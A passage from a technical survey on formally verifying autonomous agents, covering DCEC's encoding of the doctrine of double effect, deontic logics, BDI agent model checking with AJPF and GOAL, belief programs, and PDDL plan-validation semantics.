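A prover for DCEC must not treat K and B as ordinary predicates. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord give the example of an agent who knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but does not know that the killer is Moe. Moe is the owner of the knife. These three statements can all be true, but a first-order prover may replace "the owner of the knife" with "Moe" wherever it occurs and derive that the agent knows that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the second statement.

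Their program, ShadowProver, prevents this by a technique called shadowing. The program replaces each formula that begins with a modal operator by a new propositional letter and passes the result to a standard first-order prover, which cannot substitute anything inside a letter. If that prover fails, ShadowProver applies the modal rules to derive more formulas and tries again.

### The doctrine of double effect in formulas

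According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, causing a harm as a merely foreseen side effect of a good result is sometimes permissible, even though causing the same harm as a means to that result would be wrong. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord turn this doctrine into conditions on an action α that agent *a* performs at time *t* in situation σ. Γ is the background information, μ assigns a utility to each fluent at each time, γ is a positive threshold, and *H* is the last moment considered. Γ ⊢ φ means that Γ proves φ, and Γ ⊬ φ means that it does not. The formulas below follow their paper's wording of each clause.

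- **F1.** The action is not forbidden: Γ ⊬ O(*a*, *t*, σ, ¬happens(action(*a*, α), *t*)).
- **F2.** The net utility exceeds the threshold: Γ ⊢ Σ (Σ μ(*f*, *y*) − Σ μ(*g*, *y*)) > γ. The outer sum runs over the moments *y* from *t* + 1 to *H*, and the inner sums over the fluents *f* that α initiates and the fluents *g* that it terminates.
- **F3a.** The agent intends at least one good effect: Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *y*)) for some good *f* that α initiates, or Γ ⊢ I(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*f*, *y*)) for some bad *f* that it terminates.
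- **F3b.** The agent intends no bad effect: Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, Holds(*f*, *y*)) for every bad *f* that α initiates, and Γ ⊬ I(*a*, *t*, ¬Holds(*f*, *y*)) for every good *f* that it terminates.
- **F4.** No bad effect is a means to a good one: Γ ⊢ ¬▷(Holds(*f*, *t*₁), Holds(*g*, *t*₂)) for every bad *f* and good *g*, with matching conditions for effects that consist in a fluent ceasing to hold.

The symbol ▷ stands for "is a means to". To test whether *f* is a means to a later *g*, the program deletes from Γ every formula that mentions an object involved in *f*. If *g* then no longer comes about, *f* was a means to it.

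The paper's informal doctrine has a fifth clause, that the agent would rather not be in the situation at all. This clause requires reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and the authors leave it for later. Other implementations also omit intentions. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems* (2022) describes a system by Fiona Berreby and colleagues that rejects an action if it is intrinsically bad, if one of its bad effects leads to a good one, or if its effects are bad overall.

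### Two trolley cases

The test cases come from experiments on moral judgment by the psychologist Marc Hauser and colleagues. In each, a runaway trolley is heading for two people who cannot get out of the way. In the first, the robot can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, the robot can push the third person in front of the trolley, which would stop it but kill him.

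Γ contains the premise that the robot ought to save the two people. The robot knows it is in this situation and believes it has this obligation, so the third rule yields the intention that neither of them dies, and F3a holds. No proof shows that either action is forbidden or that the robot intends the third person's death, so F1 and F3b hold too. The premise about saving the two people doesn't quite fit the calculus's published grammar, which requires the object of an obligation to be an action that happens or doesn't happen, but the 2019 fragment allows any formula there.

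For F2, each death has utility −1 and the threshold is 0.5. The robot prevents two deaths and causes one, for a net gain of 1 at each moment up to the horizon. This requires counting a prevented death as a terminated one. Read literally, the formula gives −1, because nobody is dead when the robot acts and so there is no death to terminate.

The cases differ only in F4. If the program deletes everything about the third person from the first case, the switch still diverts the trolley and the two people live, so his death is a side effect and switching is permissible. If it deletes him from the second case, nothing stops the trolley, so his death is a means and pushing is not permissible.

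| | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in Γ | 39 | 38 |
| Simulation without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulation with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Time to check F4 | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |
| Result for F4 | holds | fails |

ShadowProver needed another 0.57 seconds to check F1, F3a and F3b for both cases together. These times are short, but the cases are small and the programmers wrote the main obligation by hand. The authors would ideally like the robot to derive it from more basic premises.

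Soundness gives limited protection here because F1 and F3b hold when a proof is *missing*. A sound prover never derives a false prohibition from true premises, but it may miss a real one, and the action then passes F1. To rely on these two clauses, an operator needs a complete set of rules and a prover that finds every proof. But first-order logic is undecidable, as the authors point out, so no program can both find every proof and always report correctly when none exists.

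The definition of a means also gives wrong answers. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call it "far from perfect" and admit that it becomes unintuitive when two effects involve the same object, as when a bat hits a window and the window breaks. Such cases are common in medicine. For example, a vaccination gives a patient a sore arm and, some days later, immunity. If the program deletes every formula that mentions the patient, the remaining formulas no longer imply that she becomes immune. The sore arm therefore counts as a means to her immunity, and a robot that obeys F4 is not allowed to vaccinate her.

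Checking the clauses also requires true premises about what the system intends. The authors imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog, and both hit the dog. One car has learned to like killing dogs. Only that car's action violates the doctrine, although both cars have the same utility function and available actions. A checker therefore needs access to a system's intentions and prohibitions. The authors consider verification impossible for a complete black box, because asking it about its intentions means relying on its honesty. A classical planner's explicit goal supplies the intention, but for a learned system someone first has to find out what, if anything, it intends.

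### What soundness can mean without possible worlds

The first of the five conditions requires sound rules, and soundness is relative to a class of models. In their workshop slides *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019) accept possible worlds for necessity and possibility but not for mental states. They argue that possible worlds are not cognitively realistic, and that knowledge requires a justification, which is hard to represent with possible worlds. Instead, they want to specify the meaning of an operator by computations over proofs.

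Two complaints about the realism of possible-worlds models give no reason to prefer DCEC as it stands. The familiar one is logical omniscience, which means that agents believe everything their beliefs imply. The related one is that logically equivalent sentences are true at the same worlds, so nobody could believe one without believing the other, although people often do. DCEC has the same problems, because its second rule makes agents believe everything their beliefs imply, including all logical equivalents. The 2017 paper acknowledges that these agents are idealized, closer to organizations and strategic actors than to ordinary people, and mentions that some related calculi limit how deeply the operators can be nested. The point about justification is a better argument for DCEC, because a proof, unlike a set of worlds, can serve as the justification for a piece of knowledge.

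But if the rules fix the meaning of the operators, it is hard to see how a rule could be wrong. The 2017 paper says that a new construct is acceptable if it has "appropriate inference schemata". In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior showed the danger with an invented connective, "tonk". One of its rules leads from A to "A tonk B" and the other from "A tonk B" to B, so together they prove any statement from any other. Deciding which schemata are appropriate therefore requires a standard outside the rules. The authors rely on such a standard when they call the inference about the knife unsound, because they judge it by whether the three premises could all be true.

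An argument in the slides can serve as a reply. To show that (*p* ∧ *q*) ↔ (*q* ∧ *p*) is true in a model, one uses the clause that A → B is true exactly when, *if* A is true, B is true. The "if" in this clause belongs to the reasoning about models, and no model defines it. On this view, understanding models requires already understanding inference, so proof might as well come first. That may be right about where meaning comes from, but it provides no standard that a particular rule could fail to meet.

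The slides then define structures that can serve as models for a soundness proof. A structure consists of a set of propositional formulas and, for each agent, a further structure that represents the agent's beliefs. A propositional formula is true in the structure if the set proves it, and B(*a*, φ) is true if φ is true in the structure for *a*. The slides prove that two rules preserve truth in all such structures: resolution, a standard rule for combining "or" statements, and the same rule applied inside an agent's beliefs. The first proof works only if the set of formulas is consistent, because it skips the case in which the set proves both a formula and its negation. These results answer the objection for this small fragment. The slides leave soundness and completeness for further operators to future work.

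Obligation is harder to define. The slides tentatively define O(*a*, φ, ψ) as B(*a*, φ) → K(*a*, I(*a*, ψ)), which makes the step from a believed condition to an intention valid by definition. Under this definition, an agent who believes the condition but has no intention to act has no obligation. Nobody can then knowingly neglect a duty, although the same group has used these calculi to model people who give in to temptation. An agent who does not believe the condition has every obligation that depends on it, because a conditional with a false antecedent is true. This is also why *l* → O¬*e* was true of the company that had processed data unlawfully. It is sensible to build a robot that intends to do what it believes it must, but a robot that applied the definition to a nurse would conclude that she intends to do everything she believes she ought to do.

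Govindarajulu and colleagues still had to prove that the shadowing algorithm is sound and complete with respect to a core set of rules. This proof concerns the fourth condition, whether the program draws conclusions only by applying the rules, and it would be needed even if the rules had a perfect semantics.

### Obligation based on expected utility

*A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021) starts from models. Stit logics, named for "seeing to it that", describe what agents bring about in a tree of possible futures. Each complete path through the tree is called a history and has a numerical value. Agents assign probabilities to histories and believe whatever has probability 1 given their information. Based on its beliefs, an agent ought to bring about φ exactly when, in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one, every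 action with the highest expected value results in φ.

The paper's example comes from the film *The Verdict*. An anaesthetic is deadly for a patient who has eaten recently. The patient has eaten, but the chart wrongly suggests otherwise, so the anaesthetist gives the drug and the patient dies. The example assigns the value 1 to a successful anaesthetic, 0 to withholding it and −1 to the death. If the anaesthetist's probability that the patient has eaten is *q*, giving the drug has an expected value of (1 − *q*) − *q* = 1 − 2*q*. Given her beliefs, she therefore ought to give it whenever *q* is below one half. Objectively, she ought to withhold it, and the logic has a separate operator for objective obligation. The paper uses the difference between the two obligations to explain why she may be excused.

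The threshold of one half depends entirely on the chosen values. If the death counted as −100, she would have to withhold the drug unless *q* were below 1/101. A soundness proof cannot show which value is right.

Unlike DCEC, the logic has a proof system with soundness, completeness and decidability results. Decidability means that a program can always determine whether a formula is a theorem, so it can reliably report that no proof exists. These results cover a wider class of models than the one in the example, with a separate value function for each of three kinds of "ought". Soundness still holds when the three functions are the same, but completeness may not, because more formulas could be valid in that case.

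In exchange, the logic omits quantifiers and intentions. Without intentions or a separate test for means, it cannot express the doctrine of double effect, and it reverses the verdict on the second trolley case. Each death has a value of −1, and pushing results in one death while doing nothing results in two, so the robot ought to push.

### Obligations that actions create

Neither DCEC nor the stit logic explains how an action creates a duty or when the duty ends. In the 2017 list of rules for DCEC, O appears only in the rule that leads to intentions. *Obligation-Producing Actions in Situation Calculus* (Kalala, Kiringa and Yeap, 2026) addresses this gap using the situation calculus, which represents a situation as the sequence of actions performed so far. The paper adds an accessibility relation between situations and defines a formula as obligatory in a situation if it is true in every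 accessible one. Standard deontic logic defines obligation the same way, using worlds instead of situations, but here actions can change which situations are accessible.

In their example, unlocking a door creates an obligation to get it locked. Locking it ends this obligation and creates another, to notify the manager, which ends with the notification. Their correctness theorem has three parts:

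- An obligation-producing action makes its associated fluent obligatory.
- An obligation ends when an action leaves the fluent true.
- Until then, the obligation persists.

A second theorem concerns regression, a method that removes actions one at a time until a question about a later situation becomes a question about the initial one. A planner could use regression to work out, before acting, which duties a plan would create.

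The paper's proofs are incomplete. It omits the proof of the theorem's first part for lack of space, and the proof of the third part because the arguments are similar to those for the second. The proof of the second part assumes that the action does not produce an obligation, but the theorem does not state this restriction. In the paper's own example of a duty that ends, locking the door produces an obligation to notify the manager, so the proof does not cover that example.

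The second part also works only for duties to achieve something. If the company had a duty to keep Peter's data, the duty would end after its next action that left the data in place, and the company could then delete the data. Kalala and colleagues leave violations and contrary-to-duty obligations to future work. In their calculus, obligations also depend on which actions have occurred, regardless of what the agent believes about them, so someone who unlocks a door by accident acquires a duty to lock it even if they have no reason to believe they have that duty.

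## Agent programs that act on beliefs

A calculus like DCEC derives a robot's intentions from formulas that someone has written about the robot. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, by contrast, is the robot's controller. It stores beliefs and goals as data and looks them up to choose its next action. The statement "The robot never leaves while it believes that someone is trapped" therefore describes what is in the computer's memory at each moment, and software can check whether it is true of every run.

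### Beliefs, goals and plans

A BDI program computes what it believes from a stored set of formulas, the belief base. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. A programmer writes the plans in advance. In Gwendolen, a BDI language designed for verification, a plan has the form

trigger : guard ← body.

The trigger is usually a new belief or a new goal. The guard is a condition on the agent's current beliefs and goals. The body lists steps, such as adding a belief, dropping a goal or sending a command to a motor.

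The program runs in a cycle. It reads the sensors and updates its beliefs, selects a plan whose trigger has occurred and whose guard is true, carries out the next step of that plan, and starts again. If it has a goal to achieve something, it keeps trying the plans for that goal until it believes it has succeeded. A security robot with the goal of locking a door stops trying when "the door is locked" enters its belief base, whether or not the door is actually locked.

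### What a GOAL program means

*Agent Programming with Declarative Goals* introduced the language GOAL. In most earlier agent languages, a goal was a task to carry out, not a description of a state to reach. According to the paper, this made it impossible to verify agent programs with logics that have operators for both beliefs and goals, because the goal operator had nothing suitable in the program to refer to.

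In GOAL, goals are formulas. The state of an agent is a pair (Σ, Γ), where Σ is the belief base and Γ the goal base, and the program's own data settle when a statement about beliefs or goals is true. Jensen, in *Machine-checked Verification of Cognitive Agents* (2022), uses these two clauses:

BΦ is true in (Σ, Γ) exactly when Σ entails Φ.

GΦ is true in (Σ, Γ) exactly when Σ does not entail Φ and some formula in Γ entails Φ.

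This logic does not use possible worlds. As in the logics that do, an agent believes everything its belief base entails, but its separate goals do not combine into a joint goal. An agent with the single goal "be at home and watch a film" also has the goal of being at home. If it has "be at home" and "watch a film" as two separate goals, it does not have the joint goal, because it could watch the film somewhere else.

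In GOAL, an agent's belief base must be consistent and must not entail any of its goals, and each goal must be possible to satisfy. *Towards Verifying GOAL Agents in Isabelle/HOL* (Jensen, 2021) proves in the proof assistant that every formula derivable in a small proof system for the belief operator B and the goal operator G is true in every state that meets these three conditions. One of the axioms is ¬B⊥, which means that the agent does not believe a contradiction.

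The restriction matters in practice. If an agent's belief base contains both "the door is locked" and "the door is not locked", it entails everything, so ¬B⊥ is false and the soundness theorem no longer applies. By the second clause, the agent also has no goals left, because GOAL treats a goal as achieved and deletes it as soon as the beliefs entail it. As Jensen points out, anyone who changes an agent's state must prove that the new state still meets the conditions.

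### Proving that a GOAL agent gets somewhere

The 2022 formalization adds actions. Each action has a condition on the agent's beliefs and goals, and the agent can execute it only when the condition is true. A trace is an infinite sequence of states and scheduled actions. If a scheduled action's condition is false, the state does not change. A trace is fair if every action is scheduled infinitely often. Jensen defines the agent as the set of all fair traces that start from its initial state, so a theorem about the agent applies to every such trace.

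To prove that a state where φ is true eventually leads to one where ψ is true, it is enough to check two conditions. Every action taken in a state where φ is true and ψ is false must lead to a state where φ or ψ is true, and at least one action must always lead from such a state directly to one where ψ is true. Fairness guarantees that the program eventually executes that action, so it must reach a state where ψ is true.

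Suppose a robot believes it is at the door and has the goal that the door is locked. Call this condition φ, and let ψ be the condition that the robot believes the door is locked. Its two actions are turning the bolt, which adds "the door is locked" to its beliefs, and waiting, which changes nothing. Waiting preserves φ and turning the bolt leads to ψ, so in every fair trace the robot comes to believe that the door is locked. The proof holds even if the bolt is jammed, because it covers only the robot's beliefs.

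The framework takes about 2,400 lines of Isabelle, and a worked example from a block-moving test world takes another 1,100. The theorems may not fully apply to the agent that runs, because Jensen had described a mechanical translation from GOAL code into the logic but did not formalize it, and the worked example is a much simplified version of real code. So the fourth of the five conditions, that the program derives only by the rules, still depends partly on a translation that the proof assistant has not checked.

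Jensen assumes that only the agent changes its mental state and that each action has a fixed result, so the framework cannot model a sensor reporting that a bolt has jammed. The framework also covers only one agent. Jensen lists both restrictions as limitations and sees no easy way to remove them.

### Checking the code that runs

Model checking is an alternative to writing proofs. A model checker explores every possible run of a system and tests a property on each, which works if the system has finitely many states. AJPF (Agent Java PathFinder) explores the program itself, whereas most model checkers explore a description of it. The interpreter for Gwendolen is a Java program, and AJPF runs it on a virtual machine that records every point where the run could have gone differently, then goes back and tries the other options.

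Properties for AJPF combine temporal logic, where □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment", with operators for beliefs, goals, intentions and actions. B*f* is true when the agent's stored beliefs and its program's inference rules together yield *f*, which must be a single atomic statement such as "a human is in this square". A property can state that the agent does not believe *f*, written ¬B*f*, but it cannot state that the agent believes *f* is false. Two incompatible atoms, such as "locked" and "open", can both be in the belief base without implying anything else, unlike a contradiction in GOAL.

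### A robot that searches for survivors

In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2018), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues verified a Gwendolen program for a robot that searches collapsed buildings after an earthquake. The building is a three-by-three grid of squares, and the robot can detect a person only in its own square. It moves from one unchecked square to another until it sees a person or believes the whole area is empty.

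AJPF needs some source of perceptions, since otherwise the robot would never see anyone. Dennis and colleagues did not model rubble or cameras. Whenever the robot asks for its perceptions, the test environment decides at random whether it sees a human, and AJPF treats each random choice as a point where it must explore both options. The result therefore holds for every sequence of sightings, including absurd ones. Two of the verified properties are:

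1. Whenever the robot believes it can leave, it believes either that it has found the human or that the area is empty.
2. If the robot never believes it sees the human, then for every square in the grid, it eventually believes that it is in that square.

The second property does not guarantee a thorough search or establish whether the human is there. The robot may never see anyone because the building is empty, or because its camera is broken and it has driven past someone. The property can hold even if the robot does not visit all the squares. In the published code, the robot adds the belief that it is in the next square just before it sends the command to move there. If its motors were dead, it would stay in the first square but come to believe that it had been in all nine, and the property would still be satisfied.

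When the robot is in a square and does not believe that a human is there, the program also has it store the belief that the square is empty and move on. Once it has stored this belief for every square, a rule lets it conclude that the area is empty, and it may leave. A robot with a broken camera would therefore abandon a survivor and satisfy the first property too.

Dennis and colleagues acknowledge this and add three assumptions to prove the stronger claim: the robot believes it sees the human exactly when they are in the same square, it believes it is in a square exactly when it is there, and the human stays in one square. Suppose the robot never enters the human's square. By the first assumption, it never believes it sees the human. By the second property, it eventually believes it is in the human's square, and by the second assumption it is there, which is a contradiction. So the robot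 does enter the square, and the first assumption then implies that it sees the human. An automated prover confirmed the argument for the small grid. The proof fails without the third assumption because a moving human could always be in a different square from the robot.

The same method applies to a pair of robots. One, the searcher, sends a message when it finds someone, and the other, the lifter, removes the rubble. AJPF checks each robot separately with arbitrary perceptions and messages, and a short proof then combines the results under the explicit assumption that messages arrive. In one version, the lifter keeps working until its sensors report that the rubble is gone. No one can prove that this lifter will ever believe the human is free, because the report may never come. AJPF did verify that once the lifter believes a human is in some square, it eventually either intends to free the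 human or believes the human is free.

### How quickly the number of states grows

The paper reports state counts and running times for a larger program, which controls satellites flying in formation. The researchers ran AJPF on an ordinary laptop.

| What AJPF checked | Failures allowed | States | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A satellite eventually believes it is holding its position | none | 33 | 10 s |
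| The same, if switching fuel lines repairs the thruster | one thruster | 2,890 | 7 min 19 s |
| It eventually believes it is holding its position or has a broken thruster | all three thrusters | 16,609 | 1 h 18 min 42 s |
| The leader eventually believes that a square formation has become a line | none | 3,333 | 1 h 5 min 21 s |

All four results also depend on favorable assumptions about the environment, for example that planning succeeds or that the other satellites respond. The second row covers only one thruster because the researchers could not build the larger automaton in a reasonable time. These programs have very few kinds of perception, and each additional kind multiplies the combinations that AJPF has to explore.

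The "arbitrary" perceptions also have limits. For the satellites, the researchers listed the possible inputs by hand from the component that turns sensor data into beliefs, then shortened the list. The inputs can change only when the agent acts, because the researchers treat reasoning as instantaneous. A new reading that arrives halfway through a chain of reasoning is therefore outside the class of models that the result covers, which is the second of the five conditions.

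Within these limits, the method found real errors. Although the team had already tested the satellite program in simulation and on physical test equipment, AJPF found cases that the plans did not handle, such as a report of a newly broken thruster after the satellite had aborted its manoeuvre. The programmers added plans for these cases.

### A platoon of vehicles

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applied the same tools to a line of road vehicles in which a professional drives the first and the others follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in the middle sends a request to the leader. The leader tells the vehicle that will be behind the newcomer to drop back until there is a gap of about 17 metres, then agrees to the request. The joining vehicle changes lane and closes up under automatic speed control, and switches to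 automatic steering when less than 20 metres from the vehicle ahead. The leader then has the gap closed to about 5 metres.

Each follower runs a Gwendolen program that makes these decisions, in simulation and on the real vehicle the team was developing. AJPF verified, among other properties, that:

- a vehicle with the goal of joining that never believes it has the leader's agreement never starts to change lane
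- a vehicle that never believes it is close enough to the one ahead never switches on automatic steering
- a vehicle that wants to leave but never believes it has permission never switches off automatic speed control.

The agent verification took around 12 hours. The first property covers less than it seems to, because a human driver changes lanes and the program only starts the procedure. If the driver pulls across without waiting for the program, the vehicle ends up in the wrong place but the property still holds.

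AJPF cannot handle time limits, and it is too slow for a whole platoon. Kamali and colleagues therefore used a second model checker, Uppaal, which works on timed automata (state diagrams with clocks). They reduced each agent to its inputs and outputs and modelled a leader with three followers. Uppaal checked the global properties in less than 3 seconds. One of these properties is that a vehicle receives agreement to join only after the vehicle behind the gap has made room.

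A theorem combines the two sets of results. If each agent has its belief properties in an untimed environment that allows everything the real one does and more, and the timed system with simplified agents has the timing properties, then the full system has both kinds of property. The theorem requires that the agents' reasoning take no time and that each property concern either beliefs or time, which excludes properties such as "The vehicle believes within five seconds that it may join". The simplified agents must also match the real code. The researchers built these agents by hand, wrote their untimed behaviour as formulas, and checked the formulas on the code with AJPF.

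The timing results show how easily a premise can be wrong. Uppaal verified that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds and leaving between 30 and 50. The paper's text gives 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change, and 5 to 15 seconds each for adjusting a gap and approaching the vehicle ahead. Joining consists of a lane change, an approach and two gap adjustments, so by these figures it should take 30 to 70 seconds. Leaving consists of one gap adjustment and one lane change, so it should take 20 to 40 seconds. Both verified intervals match exactly if adjusting a gap takes 15 to 25 seconds, so the automata probably contain a different figure from the text. Uppaal's result may be correct for the automata, but an engineer who relied on the published durations would have the wrong premise.

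A more serious gap is that the verified agent lacks two procedures the team had planned for communication delays, which are among the situations where a platoon most needs a correct decision. One procedure would keep the platoon safe during a temporary delay, and the other would dissolve it if the delay was not temporary. The team left them out because AJPF could no longer verify any property when the program included them.

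### The case for verifying decisions

Dennis and colleagues argue that verification of the agent should focus on its beliefs, because the most crucial thing to establish is that it never deliberately makes a choice it believes to be unsafe. The agent often replaces a human pilot or operator, and certifiers want to know whether it decides as the human would, given the same information. Pilots can likewise get a licence without proof that their instruments can never fail.

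They also argue that their approach makes assumptions easier to find. To prove that a robot will in fact avoid something, researchers must model its surroundings, and the model's simplifications end up buried in its code, where a user of the result will not find them. When the proof allows arbitrary perceptions, almost nothing about the world is built in, and any assumption a stronger theorem needs appears as an explicit premise, such as that the human stays in one square. This approach applies the usual reply to Smith's objection.

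Their cruise-control example is the best argument for the approach. Other researchers had used a prover for physical systems to show that cars do not collide if each accelerates only when the distance satisfies a certain safety formula. Dennis and colleagues wrote an agent that also pursues goals and follows the British Highway Code, and used AJPF to verify that it accelerates only when it believes the distance is safe. If the formula is right and the belief reflects it, the two results together rule out a collision. The verification also covered the case where the driver is reported to be braking and accelerating at once, which a faulty sensor might produce.

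The paper describes the move from facts to beliefs as replacing □¬bad with □B¬bad, and explains the second formula as "the agent never believes that something bad happens". That explanation fits □¬B bad better. An agent whose sensors are switched off has no beliefs about danger, so it trivially satisfies □¬B bad but not □B¬bad. The cruise-control property avoids this problem by requiring a positive belief in safety before the car may act. The search robot's program, by contrast, relies on the absence of a belief when it treats a square as empty because the robot has not seen anything there.

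This division of labour works only if someone also checks that the agent's beliefs are true. The early-warning system at Thule would have passed a test of whether it acted correctly on its beliefs, although its alarm was false. For the search robot, the unchecked claim is that it sees the human *exactly* when they share a square, which no real camera satisfies. Dennis and colleagues accept this and hope for probabilistic theorems instead, for example that if sensor data and actions are each right 98% of the time, then 97% of the time the agent avoids believing it is in a bad state.

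### Noisy sensors and degrees of belief

Belief programs, which Vaishak Belle and Hector Levesque proposed in 2015, build such uncertainty into the language. Any action or sensor reading may be noisy, and the program's tests refer to how strongly the agent believes something. Liu and Lakemeyer (2022), in *On the Verification of Belief Programs*, give the example of a robot that looks for coffee along a line. The coffee is at position 2. The robot is at position 0 but considers 0 and 1 equally likely. When it tries to move one step, it moves with probability 0.5 and otherwise stays put. The robot believes its sensor is exact, but the sensor actually reports coffee with probability 0.8 when the robot is at position 2, 0.1 when it is one step away, and 0 anywhere else.

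The program tells it to move and then to use the sensor. Its degrees of belief change as follows.

| Position | At the start | After moving | After a positive reading | After a negative reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 2 (coffee) | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |

We can check whether the robot has at least a 0.05 probability of becoming certain within two steps that it has reached the coffee. From position 0 the probability is exactly 0.05, because the robot moves to position 1 with probability 0.5 and gets a positive reading there with probability 0.1. The coffee is at position 2, which the robot cannot reach in one move, so whenever it is certain within two steps, it is wrong. A designer who wanted the robot to find coffee quickly might mistake this property for good news. If the robot had the right figures for its sensor, it would be only 80%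 sure after a positive reading and would carry on.

The property nevertheless fails for the program as a whole, because a verified property must hold for every permitted starting position. The world description allows the robot to start at 0 or anywhere to the left of it. From −1, the robot cannot get a positive reading within two steps, so the probability is zero.

Liu and Lakemeyer show that no algorithm can answer all such questions. Their proof uses probabilistic automata, machines that read a word letter by letter and change state at random, with probabilities that depend on the letter. It is undecidable whether some word brings such a machine into an accepting state with at least a given probability. They translate any such machine into a belief program that keeps choosing letters until its degree of belief that the machine is in an accepting state reaches the given probability. An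 algorithm that could always determine whether the program can reach this degree of belief could also determine whether such a word exists.

The problem remains undecidable even if the effects of actions cannot depend on the current state, as long as their probabilities can. It is also undecidable if the effects can depend on the state but the probabilities cannot, which rules out sensing altogether. It is not known whether the problem is decidable when neither can depend on the state.

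Verification is decidable if the property concerns a fixed number of steps and a few other restrictions apply, for example that each action has finitely many possible outcomes. There may still be infinitely many starting situations, but Liu and Lakemeyer sort them into finitely many types, and situations of the same type behave alike. For the coffee robot, the three types are a start at 0, a start at −1, and a start further left. The question about two steps is therefore decidable, but "the robot will almost certainly be sure *eventually* that it has reached the coffee" is outside this class because it doesn't fix the number of steps. Someone may still find a proof for a particular program, but an operator cannot count on a tool to give an answer every time.

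### Whether a language model has beliefs in this sense

All these results depend on a precise meaning for "the agent believes *p*". In GOAL it means that the belief base entails *p*, and in AJPF that the stored beliefs and the program's rules yield *p*. A language model has no belief base. It produces text in response to a prompt, so the obvious substitute is to count *p* as a belief if the model affirms *p* when asked, though its answer may change with the wording of the question.

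The axioms of GOAL can then be used to test a language model. A model that affirms both a statement and its negation has no consistent set of beliefs. It should affirm "*p* and *q*" exactly when it affirms *p* and affirms *q*, and if it affirms *p* and "if *p*, then *q*", it should affirm *q*. A GOAL agent with a consistent belief base cannot fail these tests, because the axioms follow from the definition of B. Whether a language model passes them is an empirical question. A single failure shows that the axioms do not hold for its answers, but a high score on a sample of questions is only weak evidence that its answers to other questions would be consistent.

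In a BDI program, the guard of a plan reads the same belief base that defines B, so AJPF can establish that the car accelerates only if it believes the distance is safe. If a language model controlled the car directly, nothing in its construction would tie its decision to accelerate to its answer when asked whether the distance is safe, even if all its answers were consistent with one another. The property would be a claim about two outputs of the same network, with no guard for a model checker to inspect.

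It is safer to keep the learned component out of the decision. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) proposes this for robots in places such as nuclear waste stores. A BDI agent makes the high-level decisions, and machine learning is confined to narrower tasks such as classifying images. A language model could be given a similarly narrow task, for instance reading a message from another driver and reporting one of a fixed list of perceptions to the agent.

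Allowing arbitrary perceptions is an advantage when a language model reads messages for the agent. If AJPF has explored every combination of the listed perceptions, the verified property holds even when the model misreads a message or its reports contradict one another. But in GOAL, two contradictory reports in the belief base would remove all the agent's goals. In either language, if a misread message leads a car to believe the distance is safe, the car will accelerate, as its verified plan requires.

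## Plan checkers proved correct

Unlike a BDI program, whose plans people write in advance, a planner works out its own plan from a description of the available actions, the starting situation and the goal. The search can be enormous, so planners use many optimizations that are hard to verify. Checking a finished plan is much simpler, because the checker only has to go through the steps once. If the checker is correct, a plan it accepts can be trusted even if the planner has bugs.

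### States, actions and a delivery

A classical planning problem, as Eriksson, Röger and Helmert define it in *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (2017), consists of a finite set of facts, a finite set of actions, an initial state and a goal. A state is the set of facts that are true in it, and every other fact is false. Each action has preconditions, facts it adds and facts it deletes. It is applicable in a state *s* if *s* contains all its preconditions, and it leads to the state

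(*s* \ deleted facts) ∪ added facts,

where \ removes facts from a set and ∪ combines two sets. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state that the previous ones produce, and the final state contains every fact in the goal.

Suppose a truck and a package are in Paris, and the goal is for the package to be in London. The plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

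| Action | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load in Paris | truck in Paris, package in Paris | package in Paris | package in truck | truck in Paris, package in truck |
| Drive from Paris to London | truck in Paris | truck in Paris | truck in London | truck in London, package in truck |
| Unload in London | truck in London, package in truck | package in truck | package in London | truck in London, package in London |

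The plan is valid because each row's preconditions are true in the state before it and the last state contains the goal. Without the first step, the truck could still drive to London, but unloading would fail because the package would not be in the truck.

Classical planning makes strong assumptions: the initial state is completely known, every action has exactly the listed effects, and nothing else changes the world. Its models therefore exclude events such as a road closure between Paris and London.

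### Adding and deleting the same fact

Most researchers write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. A domain file describes the kinds of facts and actions, and a problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) introduced the language for a planning competition and described its meaning informally.

Suppose a plan has the truck drive from Paris to Paris. This action both deletes and adds the fact "truck in Paris". If the deletion comes first, the truck is in Paris afterwards. If the addition comes first, the truck is nowhere, and the plan fails if its next step is to load the package in Paris.

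The 1998 PDDL manual does not specify whether an action's additions or deletions apply first. Its example, a briefcase that someone carries between home and office, avoids the problem because a precondition forbids moving the briefcase to where it already is. Fox and Long (2003), in *PDDL2.1*, wrote that the original language had no formal semantics but left little scope for disagreement about its core. Their formal definition applies deletions first, but *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011) applies additions first, as does Suda (2013) in *Duality in STRIPS planning*. Suda's main theorem converts forward search into backward search, and its proof works directly only if additions apply first. For his experiments on competition problems, he removed from each action's deletions every fact that the action also adds, which makes both orders give the same result.

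If preconditions and goals never contain "not", every plan that is valid when addition comes first is also valid when deletion comes first, because deleting first always leaves at least as many facts true. With negation, each order can accept plans that the other rejects. If the goal is that the truck is *not* in Paris, driving from Paris to Paris achieves it only when addition comes first. A checker with a flawless proof could therefore still accept a plan that the problem's designer would call wrong.

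### A validator verified in Isabelle

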